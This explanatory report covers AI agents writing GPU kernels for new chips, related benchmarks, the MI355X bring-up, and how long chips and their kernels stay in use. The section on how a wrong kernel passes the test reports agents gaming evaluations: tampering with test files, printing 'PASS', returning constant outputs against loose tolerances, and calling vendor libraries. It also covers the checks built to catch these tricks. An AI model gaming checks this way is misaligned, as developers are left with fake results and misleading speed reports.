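Modular had spent several years building its platform before those 14 days, and the new AMD chip was an easy case. The same matrix code, about 500 lines long, could serve the MI300, MI325 and MI355X, so the new chip didn't require a redesign like the one WGMMA kernels needed on Blackwell. Sharpe and colleagues write that Modular has also reached top performance on Blackwell, but they don't say how long that took.

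### How much of the code is independent of the chip?

Sharpe and colleagues say that 99.9% of Modular's software does not depend on the chip, but they don't explain how they counted. The engineer Patrick Toulme disagrees with the general idea of chip-independent software, arguing that the best algorithms differ between chips. If he is right, the same source code can run on every chip but can't be the fastest on all of them.

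Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *LLM-Driven Development of Portable and Performant GPU Codes* (Davis, 2026) defines performance portability as a single application's ability to run with good performance on several supercomputers. Someone who accepts 80% of the best possible speed can call a lot of existing code portable. An operator with thousands of GPUs may not accept that, because making up the missing 20% takes a quarter more chips.

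A share of the code also says little about a share of the running time. Suppose matrix multiplications take up 60% of a model's running time with the best kernels, and a portable version runs them at 65% of that speed, about what Triton managed on the B200. The whole model then takes

0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 0.65 = 1.32

times as long, even if everything else carries over perfectly. Modular's 99.9% could be correct and still leave out the code that matters most for speed. (Its own engineers did rewrite parts of that code for the MI355X.)

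Helion's attention kernel for the TPU is good evidence for Toulme's side. The faster of its two pipelines keeps all the keys and values of a text in on-chip memory. In PyTorch's test with 8,192 tokens and a head dimension of 256, these take up about 8 megabytes for each head at 16 bits. A processor on an H100 has 228 kilobytes of shared memory, so that pipeline can't run there. The best way to organize the same calculation therefore differs between the two chips.

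The measured gaps suggest that each side is right about different kernels. On older chips, and for work limited by memory bandwidth, portable code often comes within about 20% of specialized code and sometimes beats it. The gaps are much wider for arithmetic-heavy kernels on new chips. On the B200, Triton trailed cuBLAS by 30–38%, and FlashAttention-4 was more than twice as fast as a Triton kernel. AI companies spend the most money on these kernels and chips, so Toulme's objection seems to matter more for them.

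Some of that gap should close as compiler engineers add support for Blackwell, and every Triton user will benefit from that one team's work. But it may not close completely. On the H100, Triton still trailed cuBLAS by 13–24% for three of the four matrix sizes four years after NVIDIA introduced Hopper, and FlexAttention's Triton version fell further behind FlashAttention-3 over time. Sul and Ré (2026), in *Retire the Abstractions*, expect languages of this kind, including their own ThunderKittens, to fall out of use as AI agents learn to write code for each chip directly.

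## How well and how fast does AI write kernels for new chips?

An autotuner chooses among options that engineers wrote in advance. A kernel agent, an AI system that writes, runs, measures and revises kernels in a loop, can also write new options, for example to use a new instruction or reorganize a pipeline. By October 2026, the strongest model in one benchmark was writing B200 kernels that ran faster than those written by experts. But most published tests use chips that had been on the market for a year or more, so they are better evidence of how fast an agent can catch up with known techniques than of how it would perform in a chip's first weeks.

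### The loop

*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The agent gets a description of an operation, a slow but correct PyTorch version of it, and a file with an empty function. It writes a kernel, compiles it and submits it to a program that checks the results and measures the running time. If the kernel fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. If it works, the agent can run a profiler, which shows what the chip spends its time waiting for, and then revise the code. The benchmark stops the agent after 350 turns and takes its fastest correct version as the result.

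Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026), in *KERNELARC*, describe one such run in detail. They gave a single agent eight hours on an H100 to speed up the multiplication of two 4096-by-4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The agent started from a textbook kernel and kept 17 improvements:

| Stage | TFLOPS |
|---|---|
| Textbook kernel | 4.6 |
| More reuse of data, still without tensor cores | 19.3 |
| WGMMA, TMA, larger tiles and overlapped loading | 541 |
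| Separate threads for loading and multiplying | 617 |
| Shorter waits and faster writing of results | 720 |
| Caching and other late refinements | 766 |
| cuBLAS in the same test | 742 |

The final kernel reached 77% of the chip's peak, close to the usual ceiling of 80–85%, and beat NVIDIA's library by 3.2%. Nobody edited the code during the run, but people had written the agent a detailed playbook for Hopper. It listed the techniques in order, with each one's requirements, expected profiler results and common problems. By then the H100 was four years old, and FlashAttention-3 had used most of the main techniques two years earlier.

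The lead over cuBLAS also depends on the test. The agent's kernel was still behind at 720 TFLOPS, and one of the refinements that took it past 742 was storing a transposed copy of a matrix between calls. That helps when a program multiplies the same matrix repeatedly, as the test did. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that the core of their kernel is faster than NVIDIA's.

Agents spend much of their time waiting for tests. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of 40 attempts at NVIDIA in which the language model took 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling took 79%. At that ratio, a model that answered instantly would make the loop only 1 ÷ 0.79 = 1.27 times as fast. A better model can still save a lot of time by needing fewer attempts.

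Hari and colleagues tried to reduce wasted attempts by having the agent write in µCUTLASS, a small language for describing kernels. The agent writes 10 to 20 lines that specify choices such as tile shape, number format and schedule. A compiler rejects impossible combinations and turns the rest into code for CUTLASS, NVIDIA's kernel library. The researchers also gave the agent an estimate of the fastest possible time for each problem so it could tell when to stop.

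The test used an H100 and 59 problems from KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch programs that agents try to speed up. When GPT-5-mini, a small and by now dated model, wrote the low-level code itself, its kernels ran at 0.40 times PyTorch's speed. Its kernels reached 1.27 times PyTorch's speed with µCUTLASS, and 1.56 times with both µCUTLASS and the time estimates. The stronger GPT-5 reached 2.07 times with both. The language helped the weakest model most, and the KernelArc agent, which used the much newer Claude Opus 5, managed well with low-level code. A language like µCUTLASS needs new features whenever a chip brings new instructions, so it also has a limited shelf life.

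Hari and colleagues argue that agents are a necessity because, without AI, many developers may not finish optimizing for one GPU generation before the next one arrives. They give no measurements for this, but FlashAttention-3 fits the description, since its production-ready library came out after NVIDIA introduced Blackwell.

### How a wrong kernel passes the test

The agent keeps the kernel with the highest test score, so if the test is weak, it can end up with a kernel that does no useful work. Most tests run the kernel on random inputs and compare its output with the reference, allowing small rounding differences. Suppose the operation averages 100,000 random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct answer is typically about 0.003 away from zero. If the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that ignores its input and always returns zero will nearly always pass. Testing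 it on five random inputs hardly helps, and the way to fix the test is to use inputs whose average is far from zero.

An agent can also pass a well-designed test without writing a real kernel, by calling PyTorch or the chip maker's library. This gives correct results and sometimes good speed, but it doesn't help on a new chip whose library isn't ready.

Some agents tamper with the test. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) examines the code of AMD's agent tools. One tool prevents the agent from changing the test files, so that it can't fake a correct result by rewriting the reference. Another looks for kernels that just print "PASS". AMD also had to fix a bug in its kernel agent, GEAK, that sometimes made it measure the original kernel instead of the agent's new version. Shan and colleagues conclude that writing a kernel is now easier than trusting its measured speed.

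Hari and colleagues found that without a check for cheating, their reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high. Part of their check compares each kernel's running time with the fastest time the hardware allows for the required work. A kernel that beats this limit has probably skipped some of that work.

But a kernel can also beat the limit without cheating, if it does less work. One of Li and colleagues' tasks comes from Muon, a method for training models. It updates a 4096-by-11,008 matrix X five times. Each update multiplies X by its transpose to get a 4096-by-4096 matrix R, forms a polynomial P from R, and replaces X with P times X. Done directly, the five updates need ten large multiplications involving X and five smaller ones to square R.

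The expert version updates R without using X and combines several polynomials into a single matrix Q. It applies Q to X only twice, once after the second update to limit rounding errors and once at the end. It also calculates R from X twice, which brings the total to four large multiplications and about 14 small ones. A small multiplication takes 37% as much computation as a large one, so the total falls from the equivalent of 11.9 large multiplications to 9.2, or by about a fifth. Most of these products are also symmetric, so the kernel can calculate only half of each symmetric one.

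Some of the agents' Muon kernels ran faster than the limit calculated from the PyTorch version, and a standard scoring formula then gave scores above 1 or below zero. Li and colleagues dropped that formula. Such a limit is therefore useful for choosing which kernels to inspect, but beating it doesn't prove cheating.

A weak baseline can make a legitimate kernel look better than it is. In Li and colleagues' tasks, the expert kernels are about 42 times as fast as the PyTorch versions, so a kernel that is ten times as fast as PyTorch may still be poor. Kundu and colleagues report an attention kernel that is 61,973 times as fast as its PyTorch reference and 144 times as fast as a supposedly optimized baseline. On another task, their entry was only 1.06 times as fast as the optimized baseline. Both entries ranked first on a public leaderboard in August 2026.

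### Results at Google, Meta and NVIDIA

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the best ones. Google used it to find better rules for dividing work into tiles in a matrix-multiplication kernel for training its Gemini models on TPUs. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, since a 23% speedup saves about 19% of a kernel's own time. Google also reported that the work took days instead of months. Engineers already use autotuners to choose tile sizes, so this result doesn't show that AlphaEvolve could redesign a kernel for a new chip.

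Meta's KernelEvolve is closer to that problem because it writes kernels for Meta's own MTIA chips as well as for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. Language models are trained on plenty of public code for NVIDIA's chips but very little for MTIA, so KernelEvolve looks up notes about the hardware and adds them to the model's instructions. Meta reported correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems and for 160 basic PyTorch operations on three kinds of hardware, and said development times fell from weeks to hours. These results mainly concern correctness. For a chip that has no mature library, a correct kernel is already valuable, because a model can't run on the chip until every operation has one.

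AVO, an agent system NVIDIA published in March 2026, spent seven days improving attention on the B200, a Blackwell chip. Experts had worked on Blackwell attention since at least 2025. AVO's kernel was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. The agent then needed only about 30 minutes to adapt the kernel to a common variant in which several query heads share the same keys and values. AVO's speed gains are small compared with the gap between FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-4, which is roughly fourfold in the backward pass, so most of the speed came from the experts' earlier work.

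### Atrex-Bench and the 10% score

Companies tend to report successes, but benchmarks also record failures. One of the harshest benchmarks is Atrex-Bench, which Yang, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026 in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* It has 30 operations that Alibaba runs in production, with 440 combinations of sizes. Each operation is weighted by the GPU time it uses there, so one attention operation makes up 36% of the score. The score is the share of the roofline that the kernels reach, and an operation without any correct kernel gets zero.

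The chip was a non-NVIDIA accelerator that Yang and colleagues don't name, though its software suggests an AMD GPU. The agents had to use FlyDSL, a kernel language the models had hardly seen in training, so they had to learn it from the material provided. This makes the test a rough stand-in for programming an unfamiliar chip.

| Model | Correct results | Running time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted share of roofline | Speed relative to production kernels |
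|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99× |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19× |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33× |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33× |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12× |

The last column gives the median over the operations each model got right. The FlyDSL column shows how often the weaker models avoided the task. Kimi-K2.6 got 23 operations fully right, but its code spent most of its running time in FlyDSL on only ten operations. For the rest, it mostly relied on PyTorch or ready-made library kernels.

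On the median operation, Opus 4.7 nearly matched the production kernel (last column) while reaching about 10% of the roofline. The production kernels must therefore often be far from the roofline themselves, and the best score of 10.7% does not mean that experts would be ten times as fast. In one attention test for text generation, the production kernel reached only about 0.3% of the roofline, because the job was so small that starting the kernels and spreading the work took most of the time.

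The agents did much worse on operations limited by arithmetic than on those limited by memory. Opus 4.7 reached a median of 20.7% of the roofline on memory-limited operations and 0.9% on arithmetic-limited ones. GPT-5.5 reached a median of 7.4% on the arithmetic-limited operations, which explains most of its higher score. Arithmetic-limited kernels need tensor cores and a carefully timed pipeline, the parts that change most from one chip to the next. The score is therefore a good reason to worry about how agents will do on new chips, even though it understates how close they came to production code.

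For three operations, Yang and colleagues then gave Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max a profiler, a library of notes and reference kernels, and a longer loop in which they changed one thing at a time. When an agent stopped producing new ideas, a fresh copy took over without seeing some of the failed attempts. The six kernels had run at 0.03 to 0.78 times the speed of the production versions, but after these changes all six were 6% to 31% faster.

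In the most dramatic case, Qwen3.7-Max had avoided FlyDSL entirely, and its version took 2.8 milliseconds. With help, it wrote a kernel that took 79 microseconds, compared with 95 for the production kernel. But the agent adapted a FlyDSL kernel for the same operation that was already in the library, and there may be no such example for a new chip.

The tests also covered only one size per operation, with a single timed run. In the attention test, each query had 72 numbers, an awkward length for the chip's matrix units, and the production kernel reached 36% of the roofline. Opus 4.7 reached 42% with a kernel made for that case. An operator could use such a kernel for a common size, but it wouldn't replace a library that has to handle every size.

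### D2K-Bench and the experts' designs

Three months later, D2K-Bench tested newer models and reported a much better result. Li and colleagues chose 26 operations for which experts had found a better design than the obvious one, and took the expert kernels from software such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. Each agent did every task twice, once without help and once with a written explanation of the experts' design. The explanation covered the algorithm, the movement of data and the use of the hardware, but not the code or the exact settings.

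The table gives the agents' speed on the B200 as a share of the experts' speed:

| Model | On its own | With the experts' design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 115% | 143% |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 59% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 56% | 86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51% | 58% |
| Kimi-K3 | 50% | 59% |

The first three models solved every task correctly. The other two failed some, and each failure lowered their score by a fixed penalty.

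GPT-6-Astra's result is impressive partly because the agents had to use Triton, which made poor use of Blackwell's new features in earlier tests. But the agents had the advantage of knowing each task's workloads, about three per task, and could fit their kernels to them. A single expert kernel had to serve all of those workloads and was written for a library with many other users. The experts' code was also largely public, so the models may have seen some of it in training.

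Finding the right design was a large part of the problem for the models in the middle of the table. Opus 4.8 went from 59% of the experts' speed to 99% once it had the explanation. Li and colleagues also gave the top three models the explanation in stages. GPT-6-Astra gained most from the description of the algorithm, while the other two gained more from advice on using the hardware than from advice on moving the data.

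This affects the catch-up delay. An algorithm such as the Muon shortcut works on any chip, so an agent can use it on the day a chip arrives. Advice on using the hardware has to come from someone who has already learned how the new chip behaves, and in a chip's first months it may not exist. An agent then has to work without it, as in the left-hand column of the table, where only GPT-6-Astra beat the experts.

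Running several agents together may help find designs. Kundu and colleagues also compared a single agent with a group on a task that combines a matrix multiplication with an addition, for 16 different sizes. On a scale where 1 is the hardware limit and NVIDIA's version scores 0.50, the single agent got stuck at 0.44 and the group reached 0.55. The winning entry called NVIDIA's own library instead of using a newly written kernel. It used better settings for each size and a library feature that does the addition at the same time as the multiplication. This is sensible on the B200, where the library is mature, but it wouldn't be possible on a chip without such a library.

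### Three days on the MI355X

The strongest claim about speed comes from Anthropic, which says that its Claude model cut the bring-up of AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, told the story at an AMD event in July 2026. According to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026), one engineer connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to get the machine working and left for the weekend. Brown said that a graph of the performance of Anthropic's leading model on the rack kept "going up and up and up over the weekend". AMD had offered to send engineers, and Anthropic declined. (Shan and colleagues tell it slightly differently, with Brown himself as the person who set Claude to work.)

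Anthropic gave more detail in November, in its investor presentation before its IPO. *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that the presentation compared about three days of work with Claude Mythos Preview to 6 to 12 months for the traditional method, which usually takes dozens of engineers. Claude ported or wrote nearly 100% of the kernels, with little human help, and reached a "usable" level of performance.

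According to a note in the presentation, the three days of work covered only prompt processing, for one of Anthropic's models. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) describes the same limit. A model answers a request by first processing the whole prompt at once and then generating the answer one token at a time. The first stage consists mostly of large matrix multiplications and attention over many tokens. Generating the answer depends much more on memory speed and needs different schedules, and often different kernels. Training needs still other schedules and kernels.

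The traditional figure of 6 to 12 months may cover a larger job than the three days does, including text generation, testing for production and the software that spreads a model over many chips. If so, the factor of 60 to 120 between the two figures is not a speedup on the same task.

How long a bring-up takes also depends heavily on what the team already has. Two Modular engineers needed 14 days for their MI355X demonstration, but they started from a platform built to be portable.

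Claude had a good deal to start from as well. AMD had introduced the MI355X in 2025, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated April 7, so the chip had been out for most of a year unless Anthropic used the model long before announcing it. Fierce Network calls the chip a "prior-generation" product. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which helps agents because they can read and change the code. The chip was new to Anthropic's own model and software, but vLLM and SGLang could already run other companies' models on it.

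"Usable" is vague here, because Anthropic hasn't published a speed in tokens per second or a share of the chip's peak, and the graph shows a rise but not the final level. A working version can leave a lot of room for improvement, as happened on the same chip with another model. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* starts with a version that worked and might have been called usable, yet throughput per GPU rose by up to 19 times in the three months after that first benchmark run. The best throughput rose 4.9-fold, so the larger figure probably applies to less favourable operating points.

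Both accounts come from Anthropic, which gave them when it stood to benefit from reporting a success. Brown spoke a day after the company announced a large purchase of AMD's chips, and the investor presentation was part of a share sale. Still, AMD says the purchase builds on Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X, and a company would be unlikely to commit to gigawatts of chips that its models could barely run on, although the chips Anthropic bought are a newer type.

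SemiAnalysis has had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its team prepares benchmarks for new models on release day, which often means fixing bugs in vLLM or SGLang, especially on AMD's chips. An agent downloads the instructions, starts the tests, reads the errors and often finds the cause in the serving software. With some guidance, it can also write the fix. Shan and colleagues say that their "2.5 engineers" could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. They credit the models' persistence and the number of agents that can work at once more than the models' intelligence.

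### Why a low score and a fast bring-up can both be right

The 10% in Atrex-Bench and the three days on the MI355X are compatible because they measure different things. A kernel that reaches 10% of the roofline scores poorly on that benchmark but could still be usable in a bring-up. If the agents in Atrex-Bench had been bringing up a model, the better ones would have ended up with correct versions of most operations, and for the median operation, their version would have run almost as fast as the production code.

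The conditions were also different. In the main Atrex-Bench test, the agents had to use a largely unfamiliar language, with a standard prompt and no profiling routine or library of examples. When Yang and colleagues provided both, the same models wrote kernels that beat the production ones on all three operations tested. Claude had a weekend, a rack of chips, AMD's open code and presumably Anthropic's existing kernels for other chips to translate. It also had to write kernels for only one model, which uses far fewer operations and sizes than a benchmark drawn from about 20 models.

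The models also differ. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its most capable model at the time, while Atrex-Bench tested Opus 4.7. By October, GPT-6-Astra was beating expert kernels that Opus 4.8 could match only when it had the experts' design. A benchmark result for kernel agents can go out of date in a few months, sooner than the kernels do.

The evidence that agents shorten bring-up is good, but the evidence that they shorten the rest of the catch-up delay is weaker. On the H100, part of the later gain came from better communication between chips, and none of these benchmarks measures such communication over a whole cluster. AMD's *GEAK V3* describes the company's agent GEAK as writing HIP, Triton and FlyDSL kernels. Shan and colleagues report that one GEAK rewrite raised the speed of a complete model on the MI355X by 21.8%. On the grouped multiplications that mixtures of experts need,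 GEAK stalled at about 1.1 times the original speed.

### When the chip really is new

The MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026, is a better test of how agents handle a new chip. Shan and colleagues report that its instruction set is completely different from the MI355X's. Kernels that Claude wrote for the older chip in the spring would therefore need new versions unless they were in a portable language, and even then they would need tuning. Agents can do that work too, but they start with far fewer examples.

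AMD was moving fast on the kernels. Its libraries had received well over a hundred proposed changes for the MI455X since the spring, though AMD closed about a quarter without using them. The software around the kernels was further behind. In July, PyTorch still lacked or blocked some of the most important operations on the chip and had no automatic tests running on it. vLLM could run four models on a simulator and on early chips, with unstable results. No serving program could yet spread a mixture of experts across a whole rack, which is the main reason to buy a rack. But OpenAI, a large customer with early access, had by then been running its own models on the new racks for three months, so it was ahead of the public software.

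Finding mistakes is harder in a complete system than in a single kernel. On the MI355X, one of AMD's kernels for 4-bit mixtures of experts sometimes used memory that had not been cleared. As a result, DeepSeek-R1 produced fluent but wrong text when it handled few requests at a time, and scored zero on a set of school mathematics problems. With more requests, it scored about 94%. AMD fixed the fault in June, but a milder one still lowered the score to about 80% with 64 requests at once. A test of a few typical sizes could have missed both faults, so an agent that writes a hundred kernels in a weekend needs tests that catch such errors.

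These tests need chips, and new chips are scarce. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers complained most often about a shortage of GPUs. An engineer used to need a couple of servers for work on multi-server systems. Now one engineer may run dozens of agents, each with its own subagents, and all of them need GPUs to test their code. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips in July and planned to add another 6,000 later in the year, but Shan and colleagues expected even that to leave it with less than a tenth of NVIDIA's stable capacity for internal development. The MI355X and MI455X also need separate tests because their code differs.

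## How long do old chips and their kernels stay in use?

A chip can keep running for years after its successor takes over new sales, and a kernel tuned for it saves time for as long as the chip runs. The H100 was bringing in much more revenue than the A100 by January 2023, according to *Methodology*, which explains how the research group Epoch AI estimates chip sales. Yet customers were renting 90% of the A100 capacity on offer in September 2026, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* by Ornn Data (2026), a seller of price data.

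FlashAttention-2 came out in July 2023, when its target chip, the A100, had already been superseded. More than three years later, it still has A100s to run on.

### When operators switch chips off

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) lists when cloud companies retired older NVIDIA chips. Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, which Zeoli counts as nine years after their launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies dropped the older K80 after about seven. The chips still worked in all of these cases. NVIDIA stopped supporting the V100's generation at about the same age, with the release of its CUDA 13.0 software in August 2025.

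Some estimates are much shorter. Tom's Hardware reported a claim by an unnamed Google architect that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years under heavy use. It also calculated an annual failure rate of about 9% from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, during which faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the job 220 times in 54 days. But Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. On Delta, an American research cluster, operators replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. Those rates rest on six replaced cards in total, and the H100s had been running for only 146 days, so they provide little evidence of how often older cards fail. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s for longer, five and a half years at over 80% utilization, and only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error.

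Companies that own or make the chips also report long working lives. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. NVIDIA's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts the same about A100s shipped six years earlier, as Asianet Newsable reports. They presumably meant that the chips were always busy, not that they reached their peak arithmetic rate. Both companies benefit if buyers believe that chips last, but research papers also suggest that older chips remain in use. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 15,327 citations of the A100 in research papers, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200 and 902 for Blackwell.

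Kress credited the A100's long life partly to a "vastly improved software stack". If that is right, many of those chips no longer run the kernels they started with. The first FlashAttention was out of date on the A100 after 14 months. A kernel tied to a chip is useful at most until the chip is retired, and a better kernel or a new model often makes it obsolete sooner.

### Depreciation and the dispute over it

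Company accounts contain another estimate of working life. When a company buys servers, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them, usually in equal parts. A billion dollars' worth of servers adds $167 million a year to expenses over six years, or $200 million over five. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, writes that the big cloud and AI companies commonly assumed three or four years in the past and now assume five or six. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, lists the periods in their latest annual reports:

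| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | six years, or five for some equipment | cut from six to five for that equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | raised to 5.5 for most servers in 2025 |
| Alphabet | generally six years | none stated |
| Microsoft | two to six years | none stated |
| CoreWeave | six years | raised from five in 2023 |

None of these companies lists GPUs separately, so the figures also cover ordinary servers.

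On January 1, 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long some of its equipment would stay in use, while Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development, and the change added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year. Amazon also took charges of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Meta's change cut its depreciation by $2.92 billion.

In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the industry of assuming useful lives that were too long, and estimated that this would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper is not persuaded. A useful life is how long a company plans to keep its equipment, so two companies can reasonably choose different figures for the same chip. A company that chooses too long a life has to report higher depreciation or a loss later, as Amazon did when it retired equipment early.

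The dispute continued in November 2026, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, answers that the accounting can be wrong even if the chip still works. A chip may still be useful to its owner after losing most of its value, because a new one does the same work at a much lower cost. A kernel's useful life, though, depends mainly on whether the chip is still running, and the evidence that chips run for many years is better than the evidence that they last three years or less.

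### What old chips rent for

An operator has a reason to keep a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Amazon's cloud business charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. By September 2026, the price was between $1.02 and $1.58, while power and space cost about $0.40, according to Zeoli. If the price kept falling by 18% a year, the average since 2020, it would reach $0.40 between 2031 and 2033.

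A100s will probably disappear sooner than that estimate suggests, because it ignores what newer chips could earn with the same power and floor space. Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* describes powered data-centre capacity as scarce and CoreWeave as nearly sold out. CoreWeave nevertheless signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029.

Rents don't always fall as chips age. An H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, and one-year contracts had dropped to $1.70 by October 2025, but they rose to $2.35 over the next five months. EconoTimes reports in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) that transactions averaged $2.74 on one index in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Futurum reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by about 25% in July.

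The A100 market also recovered. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100 capacity that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of it, so customers were renting about 37% more capacity than before. The spot price rose by 20% over the same period. Ornn Data also estimates the hourly price of a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, even though the generation would be over 11 years old when the contract ended, but this estimate is not an offer anyone could accept. All of these figures come from a year of shortage, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to old chips in a glut.

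An old chip's low rent can make up for its low speed. Ornn Data calculated that generating a million output tokens with gpt-oss-120b cost $0.12 on a fully used A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. The A100's lead is uncertain because the A100 and H100 results came from different serving set-ups. On an older model, Llama 2 70B, the B200 was clearly the cheapest. Still, gpt-oss-120b came out in 2025, so people were getting a new model to run on a five-year-old chip. Engineers may have reason to write new kernels for a chip long after its successor arrives.

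### How much computing power is old?

Old chips stay in use, but they make up a small part of total computing power because sales are growing quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. In 2023, it had grown about sixfold.

Suppose that sales had always grown 2.5-fold per year and that nobody ever retired a chip. The installed total would then grow at the same rate, so everything in place a year ago would make up 1/2.5 of today's total. Going back further means dividing by 2.5 again for each year:

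| Age of chips | Share of installed computing power |
|---|---|
| more than one year | 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% |
| more than two years | 1 ÷ 2.5² = 16% |
| more than three years | 1 ÷ 2.5³ = 6.4% |
| more than six years | 1 ÷ 2.5⁶ = 0.4% |

The first figure is close to what happened. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over a year, which would mean that chips more than a year old provide 38% of the total. Chips more than three years old probably provide less than 6.4%, because growth was faster in 2023. Retirements matter much less, since scrapping every chip at six years old would reduce the total by only 0.4%.

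These shares depend on how one measures a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses peak 8-bit arithmetic, by which an A100 equals about 0.32 of an H100. Memory bandwidth often limits text generation, and by that measure the 80-gigabyte A100 equals 0.61 of an H100, nearly twice as much.

### Relative and absolute value

A generation's share of the total first rises, while NVIDIA is selling it, and then falls. In Epoch AI's data on NVIDIA's chips, a generation drops below half of the company's installed computing power about four years after its introduction. The A100's generation, Ampere, shows how the drop looks from the point of view of a kernel:

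| | July–September 2023 | October–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere's installed computing power (million TFLOPS) | 870 | 820 |
| Ampere's share of NVIDIA's total | 76% | 21% |
| A 10% gain on every Ampere chip, as a share of NVIDIA's total | 7.6% | 2.1% |

The first column is the quarter in which FlashAttention-2 came out. Within 15 months, the relative value of any gain on Ampere had fallen by nearly 75%, while the absolute value, meaning the extra work those chips could do, had fallen by only 6%. An operator with many A100s has reason to care about the absolute value, but the relative value matters more for the pace of AI progress as a whole.

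### The same optimization, two years later

If an operator buys an H100 in the second half of 2023 and uses it for six years, an optimization that lets it do 10% more work from the first day adds the equivalent of 0.6 years of work. If the optimization arrives after two years, it adds 0.4 years, or 67% as much.

The delay costs more when measured in money, because rents were highest at the start. Zeoli estimates what such a chip earns after running costs if customers rent it 70% of the time, using actual rents for the first three years and $2.35 an hour after that. Adding the running costs back gives about $116,000 in rent over six years, of which $55,000 comes in the first two. If 10% more work brings in 10% more rent, the optimization is worth about $11,600 if it is available from the first day and $6,000, or 52% as much, if it arrives after two years.

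The optimization's relative value falls the most. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the chip's share of it after two years is 16% of what it was at the start. Over the rest of the chip's life, the late version's total contribution, measured as a share of the world's computing power, is also about 16% of the early version's.

The loss is smaller for a whole generation of chips, because customers buy most of them well after launch. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 39,000 H100s and H200s by the end of 2022, 0.93 million by the end of 2023 and 3.6 million by the end of 2024. If each of those chips works for six years, they provide about 21.6 million chip-years in total. By the end of September 2024, two years after shipping began, they had provided about 1.7 million. An optimization found at that point would have missed 8% of their working time, or 16% if the chips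 last only three years. Counting the H100s and H200s sold in 2025 would make the loss smaller still.

This makes FlashAttention-3 look less late than it would from its release date alone. When the paper came out in July 2024, NVIDIA had sold about 2.1 million H100s and H200s, and it sold another 1.5 million by the end of that year. A Hopper kernel was also worth more two years after the chip's launch than at the start, because Hopper's share of NVIDIA's installed computing power rose from 3% in early 2023 to 77% in late 2024. The earliest buyers lost the most from the wait, since they paid the highest prices and had the least finished software.

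Compatibility also affects how long a kernel keeps gaining new chips to run on. A WGMMA kernel runs only on Hopper, which sold until late 2025, so the number of chips it can run on will mostly shrink from now on. A Blackwell kernel compiled for the whole family can keep gaining chips until NVIDIA replaces Rubin.

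## Does one round of optimization make the next easier?

Some of the work of optimizing one kernel helps with the next, but researchers have done little to test how much of it still helps on a different chip. On the same chip, kernel agents often do better when they keep notes on past optimizations, but sometimes they do worse. No published experiment seems to have tuned kernels on one chip generation and then measured whether the notes made tuning faster on the next.

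### Algorithms and tests

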